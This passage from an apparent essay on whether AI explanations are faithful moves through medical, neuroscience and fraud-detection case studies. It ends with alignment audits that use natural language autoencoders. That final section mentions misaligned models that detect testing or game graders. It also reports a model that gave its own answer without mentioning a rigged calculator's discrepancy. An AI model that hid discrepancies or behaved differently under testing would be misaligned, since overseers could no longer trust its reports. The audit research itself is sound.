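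Neither this experiment nor the FinRegLab study compared credit analysts' judgments with the known fidelity of an explanation. A simple test could use the two models in the table above. Researchers could show analysts the observational values for each, 0.6 and 0.4 for one and 0.65 and 0.35 for the other, and ask which model penalises saving. These values would give the analysts almost no basis for an answer, but most of them should be able to identify the model immediately from the interventional values.

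## Faithful explanations that experts would reject

A credit analyst who objects to the interventional value of −0.25 for savings has found a fault in the model, because the explanation is correct. An explanation that looks wrong to an expert may be unfaithful. But it may also be faithful to a model that has learned something misleading, needs only part of the evidence an expert would use, or has learned something experts don't know yet. These cases can look the same to the expert but call for very different responses.

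### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that examined whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

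The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records contain only the 5% death rate, so an accurate model will predict 5%. A hospital that relies on this prediction will send asthma patients home, where the risk is 20%. Testing the model on other patients' records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had intensive care too.

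The project decided not to use the neural networks on patients. The researchers inferred from the rule that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't discovered. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and a network could learn from this that pregnancy is protective. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its weight on asthma and change it.

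Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates the log odds of death as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, each f_j is a curve for one input, and each f_ij covers a pair of inputs. The model has 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look through all 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a common type of model that is much harder to read.

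These graphs are faithful by construction, because the model makes its prediction by adding up the values they show. If having asthma took 0.5 off the sum (an invented figure), a patient with an otherwise 10% risk would get a prediction of 6.3%, and the asthma graph would show the 0.5 reduction. The actual graph for asthma did show a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed the last two. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, which is that these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

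A medical expert can set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Editing the graph is safer than retraining the model without the asthma input, because the retrained model could recover the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. The edited model would probably score slightly worse on the old records, in which asthma patients died less often. A team that judged models only by accuracy would therefore have a reason to keep the dangerous version.

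Suppose the team had used a neural network with two explanation tools. One tool shows asthma as lowering the risk. The other lists only age, breathing rate and blood tests, all of which doctors expect. The doctors would be right that asthma is a bad reason to predict a lower risk, but the error is in the network, not the first tool. If they reject that tool for producing medical nonsense, the team will adopt the second, and asthma patients will still be sent home.

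Whether the asthma pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients usually get. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on that care. So even with a faithful explanation, we can't judge whether a model is sound until we know what decision it will inform.

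Expert objections also have limits. The asthma effect was easy to catch because it had the wrong sign. If intensive treatment had made some other condition look less dangerous without reversing its effect, the graph would still have shown that condition raising risk, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

### Brain scans with more evidence than the model needs

A sound model can also have an explanation that experts find incomplete. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, studied networks that identify what a person is doing or feeling from a scan of brain activity. They used three datasets. In the first, 58 people either felt painful heat on the forearm or looked at a photo of an ex-partner and thought about the break-up. The networks were right on 89% of the test scans, where guessing would give 50%.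 In the second, 44 people moved a hand, a foot or their tongue (96% right, against 20% for guessing). In the third, 44 people looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools (78% right, against 25% for guessing).

Thomas and colleagues then applied nine attribution methods, each of which gives a score to every voxel, a small cube of the brain. They compared the resulting maps with two references. One was a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel separately to see whether its activity differs between states. The other was a prediction of where activity should appear, based on 13,459 published brain-imaging papers. They measured the match by mutual information:

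$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measure is zero if a voxel's value on one map, x, gives no information about its value on the other, y. Unlike a simple correlation, it can be high for a map that highlights both unusually active and unusually quiet voxels, since a network can use either.

They measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They set voxels to zero in ranked order, up to half of the total, and recorded how many they had to remove before the network did no better than guessing. A lower number is better. They also ran the two randomisation tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled labels. "Yes" in the table means a method did comparatively well.

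| Methods | Match with other evidence on the brain | Faithfulness when voxels are removed | Both randomisation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Input × Gradient | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |

The five methods that did well on faithfulness all did badly on agreement with other evidence, and the reverse was true of the four that did well on agreement.

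Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be active together, so a model can identify a state from only a few of them. If ten regions respond to faces and the model uses two, a standard analysis will find all ten, but a perfectly faithful map will highlight only those two. A neuroscientist would think the map left out most of the face network. In the real data, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces. The standard analysis also found activity in several other regions, which mainly the less faithful methods highlighted.

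This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. A researcher could do so by blanking only the regions that the faithful maps leave out and checking whether the network still works. The remaining regions might compensate, though, as they can in any ablation.

The test of faithfulness may also have favoured some methods. Input × Gradient multiplies each voxel's value by the slope of the output. In a linear model, this product is exactly how much the output changes when the voxel is set to zero, which is what the test does. Gradient and SmoothGrad ignore the sign of the slope, so they also give high scores to voxels that count against the correct answer, and removing those can make the network more confident. These two methods measure how sensitive the output is to each voxel, and a different test might have rated them higher. Four of the five "faithful" methods also did comparatively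 badly on the randomisation tests. DeepLift SHAP is the only one that did well on both the faithfulness and randomisation tests, and a neuroscientist who chose by agreement would have rejected it.

Thomas and colleagues recommend methods like DeepLift SHAP for understanding the network. For researchers who use a network only to study the brain, they recommend the methods that agree best with other evidence. The second recommendation is hard to accept in full. If a researcher picks a method because its maps resemble the standard analysis, the maps will mostly repeat that analysis, which is simpler to run and doesn't need a network. Such maps would also be unlikely to reveal anything the standard analysis missed.

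### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and Prima Mente provide a possible example of a model that has learned something experts in the field don't know. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes the DNA fragments dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on top of Pleiades predicts whether the blood came from someone with Alzheimer's disease.

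Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, so Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely on it. According to *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), simple probes showed that Pleiades represents both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. A biologist who expected methylation could have stopped at that result. But when the researchers estimated which sparse autoencoder features drove the diagnosis, nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

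They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 stretches of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in a group of 81 people. In a separate group of 25 people, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for one based on methylation.

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and for the second from 0.29 to 0.79. The intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people whether fragment length works better. The simple classifier shows only that fragment length helped to predict the diagnosis in these people, not that Pleiades uses it. The evidence about Pleiades itself comes from gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change. Removing the nine features and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a more direct test.

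Even if the explanation is faithful, fragment length may have nothing to do with the disease. Differences in fragment length might instead arise because, for instance, staff stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers'. The second group makes it less likely that a quirk of the first group's samples explains the result, but both groups could share a problem. The simple classifier's final version, which also used methylation and cell types, did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned quirks of the Alzheimer's samples would also have failed on Parkinson's.

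The report acknowledges much of this, saying that the method can't distinguish disease biology from artefacts of data collection and that validation in larger groups is under way. Goodfire's web page, *Life Sciences*, is much less careful. It calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. On the published evidence, the result is a reasonable hypothesis about Alzheimer's from a small pilot study.

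### Tumour cells beside fat

Researchers have done more testing on an older case, in bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model to predict survival from microscope images of tumours, without specifying which features pathologists consider important. Its AUC for five-year survival was about 0.7 in two validation sets. Known factors, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

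To explain the rest, they used a second network to sort small image patches into 200 similar-looking groups. The amount of each group in a tumour explained 73–80% of the variation. The model gave its highest scores, averaging 2.76, to patches with small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The next group averaged 0.97, and patches where the cancer had entered blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03.

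A pathologist could reasonably object that tumour cells beside fat may just mean that the cancer has grown deep, since there is fat outside the bowel wall, and doctors already measure depth. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at tumours in the same depth category, and the feature still predicted survival.

Pathologists described another of the ten most informative groups as out-of-focus areas of mostly low-grade tumour. The model gave this group an average score of −0.86, almost the lowest risk of the ten. It may have been responding to the low-grade tumour. But if it was responding to the blur, the method that found a promising sign of cancer also found an artefact, and the model's scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

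The tumour-fat feature then passed a test that didn't involve the model. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists learn the feature and look for it in 258 cases from an Italian hospital, without knowing which patients had died. The pathologists used glass slides and ordinary microscopes, so a quirk of the original scanner couldn't have produced the result. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with widespread tumour-fat contact died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it. Smaller amounts made no clear difference. In the main comparison, the link with deaths from the cancer itself fell just short of statistical significance.

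Pathologists had also reached a similar idea without AI. In the same year that the model's feature was reported, a German group described SARIFA, a marker defined by at least five tumour cells directly touching fat cells. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, found direct contact in 117 of 175 published examples of the model's feature and in none of 125 patches without it. Tumours with the feature also showed more activity in genes that handle fat, but fat cells use these genes too, so the extra activity may come from more fat in the sample.

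The human marker, direct contact between tumour and fat cells, may be better than the model's looser feature. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, the model's feature had no significant link with survival, although a group that small could miss a modest effect. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found that those whose tumours had direct contact died from the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those whose tumours did not. So the model seems to have learned a real pattern but defined it too broadly.

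### Telling a discovery from an artefact

People can recognise the tumour-fat feature and measure fragment length without the model, but the tumour-fat feature is more convincing because it predicts survival at another hospital, known risk factors don't account for it, and other researchers found something close to it on their own. Of these three checks, fragment length has so far had only the first, in a small test on outside data.

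But the asthma pattern might have passed most of these checks. Anyone can record asthma without a model, and it would predict survival at any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care, just as some X-ray shortcuts may work in new hospitals. The studies of tumours beside fat all use past patients, and Wulczyn and colleagues warn that differences in treatment could have affected their results. The feature may therefore predict survival under current care without showing who would benefit from chemotherapy. To find that out, researchers need trials that compare treatments in patients with and without the feature. To show that fat helps the tumour to spread, they would need laboratory experiments that block contact between the tumour and the fat.

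### Choosing methods by agreement

Developers often try several explanation methods and keep the one that experts like best. Suppose a developer has 100 models, with the invented breakdown below, and experts approve an explanation only if it matches the textbook.

| What the model uses | Number of models | Approvals for a faithful method | Approvals for a method that always shows the textbook answer |
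|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook evidence | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Something misleading | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only part of the evidence | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Something the field doesn't know | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 100 |

A perfectly faithful method can get at most 70 approvals here, so a method with 100 approvals has misdescribed at least 30 models. If the developer chooses by approval, they will pick the textbook method, and nobody will learn about the 10 faulty models or the 5 possible discoveries. The brain-scan results show how severe this could be in practice, because a researcher who kept the four methods that agreed best with other evidence would have discarded all five that did best on faithfulness.

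Preferring explanations that surprise experts would be no better, since a heatmap from a random network would surprise them too. Researchers have to test an explanation for faithfulness before experts judge it. If an expert then objects to an input that the model does use, researchers have to work out why the data contain that pattern, as they did for asthma.

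## Whether an explanation can help without being faithful

Faithfulness tests take time and need access to the model. A hospital might reasonably ask whether it can skip them if doctors make better decisions with a heatmap on the screen.

Doctors' opinions can't settle whether an explanation can help without being faithful, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it has no content. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which gave no insight into a recommendation, led to about as much reported trust as real ones. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be faithful for people to judge it useful, but it is harder to determine whether it has to be faithful to be useful by objective measures.

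### The defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces by approximating a trained model. They accept that these explanations don't replicate the model's reasoning, but argue that the explanations can still improve doctors' functional understanding of it. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. Explanations can also make doctors who work with AI more accurate. They can help a doctor justify a decision too, especially alongside information about who built the system, how they guarded against bias and how reliable it has been. People already rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgments.

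The paper tries to answer critics such as Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", because they offer rationalisations that satisfy users without improving their understanding.

Rudin shows that a simple explanation has to leave something out, but an incomplete statement can still be true. "This score would be the same whatever the applicant's savings" can be exactly true of a model that is otherwise very complicated. The argument works better against explanations that replace the model with a simpler one. If the simpler model gives the same answer as the original for 95% of patients, it is wrong about the original's answer for the other 5%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

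Functional understanding is a weaker argument for unfaithful explanations than it seems, because an explanation that helps a doctor predict how the model's output changes with its inputs has passed counterfactual prediction, a standard test of faithfulness. Hatherley and colleagues also quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealisations that are literally false. But physicists accept idealisations such as frictionless planes because the resulting predictions are nearly right. Neither argument justifies using an explanation that is wrong about which inputs matter.

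The comparison with human experts is partly fair, but hospitals also rely on exams, colleagues and years of supervised work, not only on what doctors say about their own reasoning. A model's hidden flaw, unlike one doctor's bad habit, is also repeated in every hospital that buys the software. And people are sometimes held to the same standard as models, as in US lending rules, which require the stated reasons for a decision to be the real ones whether a loan officer or a scoring model made it.

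The claim about justification is the weakest, as an example in one of the paper's footnotes shows. A manager turns down a proposal and cites a lack of money. The lack is real and a good reason to say no, but the manager's actual motive is fear of losing influence. The manager would still refuse if the money turned up, so anyone who acted on the stated reason would waste their time. A doctor who tells a patient that the model advised against surgery because of poor kidney function may mislead the patient in the same way.

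That leaves accuracy, which researchers can measure.

### Radiologists with heatmaps

Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports a trial in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. The radiologists were randomly assigned to see either a model's score for each X-ray or the same score with a heatmap. Their performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions found and the share of healthy X-rays cleared. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

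Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms in healthy patients. The published figures imply that these fell from about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays to about 10. That is a real benefit, because a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan.

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% without. This only partly matches the paper's discussion, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, which reports that experts with heatmaps were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on just five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference in overruling may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that heatmaps helped the radiologists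 catch the model's mistakes. The heatmaps seem to have made them defer more to a model that was right 90% of the time, which would raise their accuracy whether or not the heatmaps were faithful.

The improvement in overruling wrong predictions comes from the paper's other experiment, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, and the share of the model's errors that they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. The heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. A worker could look there and see whether a component was missing, which is probably easier than deciding whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a lesion. To help in this way, a heatmap only has to mark the right place.

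Senoner and colleagues didn't show anyone fake heatmaps, so we can't tell from the trial whether the radiologists benefited from what the heatmaps showed or just from having one. They found that two other methods produced similar heatmaps for the X-rays, but agreement between methods doesn't establish that the heatmaps describe how the model works.

### Arrows from a model that didn't exist

The clearest example of an unfaithful explanation that helped comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave chest X-rays and a suggested diagnosis to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. They told some of the doctors that the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In half of each doctor's cases,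 arrows pointed to the area of the X-ray that the diagnosis was based on. CHEST-AI didn't exist. A senior radiologist had prepared all the advice and arrows, so the arrows couldn't describe how an AI system worked.

The arrows raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency doctors (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The paper's title emphasises the first group, but its main analysis didn't test whether the two gains differed. The radiologists also had little room to improve, because they were already nearly always right.

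The larger problem is that the advice was always correct. Gaube and colleagues counted doctors as accurate when they agreed with it, so anything that made the advice more persuasive would have raised accuracy. In an earlier study with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. Arrows might have made that worse, and this experiment couldn't have detected it.

### Clinicians with a biased model

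Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how bad AI advice affects clinicians. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet (2024), a US government patient safety site, they recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 states and randomly assigned them to see six AI predictions with or without explanations. Some predictions came from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias.

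Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and its explanations than with no AI. Senoner and colleagues attribute 1.5 of those points to the explanations. According to pslhub's summary of the trial (2023), biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent this.

The explanations of the biased models were faithful. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the University of Michigan, reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the bias, as a heatmap over the metal letter did in the earlier X-ray example, but the clinicians still did badly. Faithfulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help. The clinicians may have done badly because they were trying to diagnose patients,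 not find faults in a model.

### When the prediction and the explanation arrive together

Many studies show users a prediction and an explanation at the same time, then credit the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) had 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assess ten patients who were starting immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer. The physicians predicted whether the treatment would at least stop the cancer from growing and how long each patient would live, first from the clinical data and then again with the model's predictions and Shapley values.

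Accuracy on the first question rose from 57% to 65%, and the share of correct estimates on the second rose from 16.5% to 22.5%. No physician saw the predictions without the explanations, so the study can't show how much each contributed to these gains. A second look at the same patient may also have helped.

The first result is also less impressive than it sounds, because a physician who always answered "yes" would have been right for the 65 of 100 patients whose cancer the treatment controlled. The published figures imply that the model mainly led physicians to answer "yes" more often. They correctly identified 87% of the patients who benefited, up from 72%, but only about 24% of those who didn't, down from about 29%.

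Physicians adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions. Specialists followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other physicians followed 63.6%. The explanations therefore seem to have given specialists very little help in telling good advice from bad. They were probably still faithful, because the model behind the first question was a logistic regression with nine inputs, which Shapley values can describe accurately.

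Other trials have measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

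### Explanations edited to please doctors

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses and a Shapley-type method that explains it. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on what an explanation could contain. These constraints brought the explanations into line with the specialists' views but did not change the network.

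In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The first explanation showed this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. After the engineers added a constraint, the explanation showed it as a reason for a higher dose. If the combination really pushed the network toward a lower dose, the first explanation had exposed a fault in the network and the new one hid it.

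After editing, the explanations' top ten factors included 80.6% of the factors specialists ranked in their own top three, up from 58.6%. In a test with eight clinicians and 40 cases, the average dosing error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the explanation as well, though the further reduction from the explanation wasn't significant. Clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

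He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations, made by shuffling the factors and their effects. These reduced the benefit of the AI and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. But the shuffled explanations were medically absurd as well as unfaithful, so the test can't show which flaw caused the harm. A fairer test of faithfulness would compare two explanations that both look sensible to a doctor, only one of which accurately describes how the network works.

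### Fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with three professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases that a model has scored as moderately risky. The study reported that explanations made the analysts' decisions significantly more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to the real job and found no benefit (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

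| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% (artificially raised) | 15% (the real rate) |
| Main measure | Accuracy and similar scores | Revenue lost to wrong decisions |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Fake explanations as a control | No | Yes, of two kinds |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

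The new measure accounts for the value of each purchase and the cost of each kind of mistake. With the values Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs the shop $80, including the risk of losing the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Suppose 15 of 100 such orders are fraudulent. An analyst who blocks ten good orders and misses five frauds is 85% accurate and costs the shop $2,300. An analyst who blocks two good orders and misses ten frauds is 88% accurate but costs the shop $3,160.

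| What the analyst saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and randomly chosen factors | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

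The irrelevant factors included the last two digits of the customer's IP address. None of the three real methods did significantly better or worse than the score alone on revenue or accuracy, and the fake explanations gave similar results. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per decision.

The switch from accuracy to revenue can't be the whole reason for the different conclusions, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second experiment either. The share of fraud may have mattered more. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch an additional 10% of the frauds but block an additional 5% of the good orders. If half the orders are fraudulent, they make 2.5 fewer mistakes per 100 orders. At the real fraud rate of 15%, they make about 2.8 more. The first result may also have been due to chance, since the sample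 was smaller. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which one was responsible.

Their own experiment also has limits. It included only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order with the fake explanations last. By then, they may have learned to ignore explanations. A small benefit could also have gone unnoticed.

The analysts' confidence didn't match their results. With real explanations, they said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. They were less confident with fake explanations than with real ones, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good.

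*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching papers to reviewers, which used a simplified task and stand-in participants. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. People did better than both groups when they saw highlights from a method that picked out passages that mattered for the match and didn't try to explain the model.

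### Which uses need a faithful explanation

The factory heatmaps, Gaube's arrows and the highlighted passages all directed people to evidence they could assess for themselves. An explanation used this way can help even if it is wrong about the model, but it has to be accurate when people use it to draw conclusions about how the model works.

| Use | What the user relies on | Does it need to be faithful? |
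|---|---|---|
| Second look at an image | What they see in the highlighted area | No |
| Ideas for research | A later experiment or new data | No |
| Deciding whether to trust a prediction | The explanation's account of the model | Yes |
| Finding a fault in the model | The same | Yes |
| Telling a patient or applicant the reasons | The same | Yes |
| Certifying that a model is safe | Nothing important being left out | Yes, and it must be complete |

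A heatmap can help a radiologist find a nodule by prompting a second look at the highlighted patch, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its prediction. The main risk is that it distracts from a lesion elsewhere. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users record their own judgment or wait 30 seconds before they see the advice. This is sensible but may not be enough, since the lung cancer physicians gave their own answers first and still followed most of the model's wrong suggestions. A hospital should therefore test the heatmaps on cases that the model gets wrong, and compare the results with those from showing the prediction alone.

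It is also hard for doctors to use a heatmap as a prompt for a second look without letting it affect their judgment of the model. In the trust experiment by Han and colleagues, a well-placed highlight raised doctors' trust even when a low score marked it as unfaithful. Software makers could help by labelling such a heatmap "areas to check" rather than "why the AI decided this".

An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model to be a useful source of research ideas, because the experiments that follow will test those ideas. Observational Shapley values were useful for this purpose in the simulated leukaemia study. The harm from an unfaithful explanation here is a wasted experiment. But a company that says its model discovered a new disease marker is making a claim about the model, and needs to show that the model uses the marker.

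To find a fault in a model, engineers need an explanation that correctly identifies the inputs the model uses, since removing the wrong shortcut leaves the real one in place. Jabbour's trial suggests that explanations should be used this way by people who are looking for faults and can test the model, because clinicians in the middle of a diagnosis may not act on an accurate warning. Stated reasons also have to be the ones the model actually used, because the law may require it and because people act on them.

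Certifying safety is the most demanding use of an explanation, because it depends on what the explanation leaves out. An explanation that covers 95% of what drives a credit score may be good enough for a refusal letter, but a dangerous behaviour could be in the other 5%. Good trial results can't rule that out, because a fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of not appearing in a trial of 50 cases.

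## Explanations in alignment audits

An alignment audit is an attempt at this kind of certification, and it has to cover hidden goals that appear only in rare situations. Anthropic audits its Claude models before release, partly by reading explanations of what happens inside them.

An alignment auditor studies the model itself, whereas a radiologist studies the lungs. No database lists the model's true goals, so auditors can't check an explanation against one, which would test both domain agreement and faithfulness. Instead, they compare explanations with their expectations, which come mostly from research on how AI systems go wrong. For example, they might expect a misaligned model to detect that it is being tested, or to aim for high scores from whatever grades its answers. An explanation that mentions one of these behaviours will sound right to an auditor who is looking for it, whether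 or not it is true.

Auditors have an advantage over most clinicians because they can usually rerun the model, change its inputs and alter its internal activity. It is harder to know which result would show that the model actually has a particular goal.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool whose output anyone can read. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses a model's internal activity and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text. It works as follows:

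1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record its activity at one layer and one position. This is a long list of numbers, h.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in four or five short passages.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
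4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the model's average activity. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If outputting the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

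This score doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a "warm start". They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it what a language model reading them would be "thinking about". Both copies are trained on these guesses first, and during the main training a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt for the guesses "deliberately leads the witness". The warm start alone gives a score of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

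The descriptions read like an account of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer was trained on another model's guesses about such thoughts. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowers the score, so there is little sign that their wording contains a hidden code.

### Findings with independent support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original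 language. These data are good evidence for the finding because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer, supported this account.

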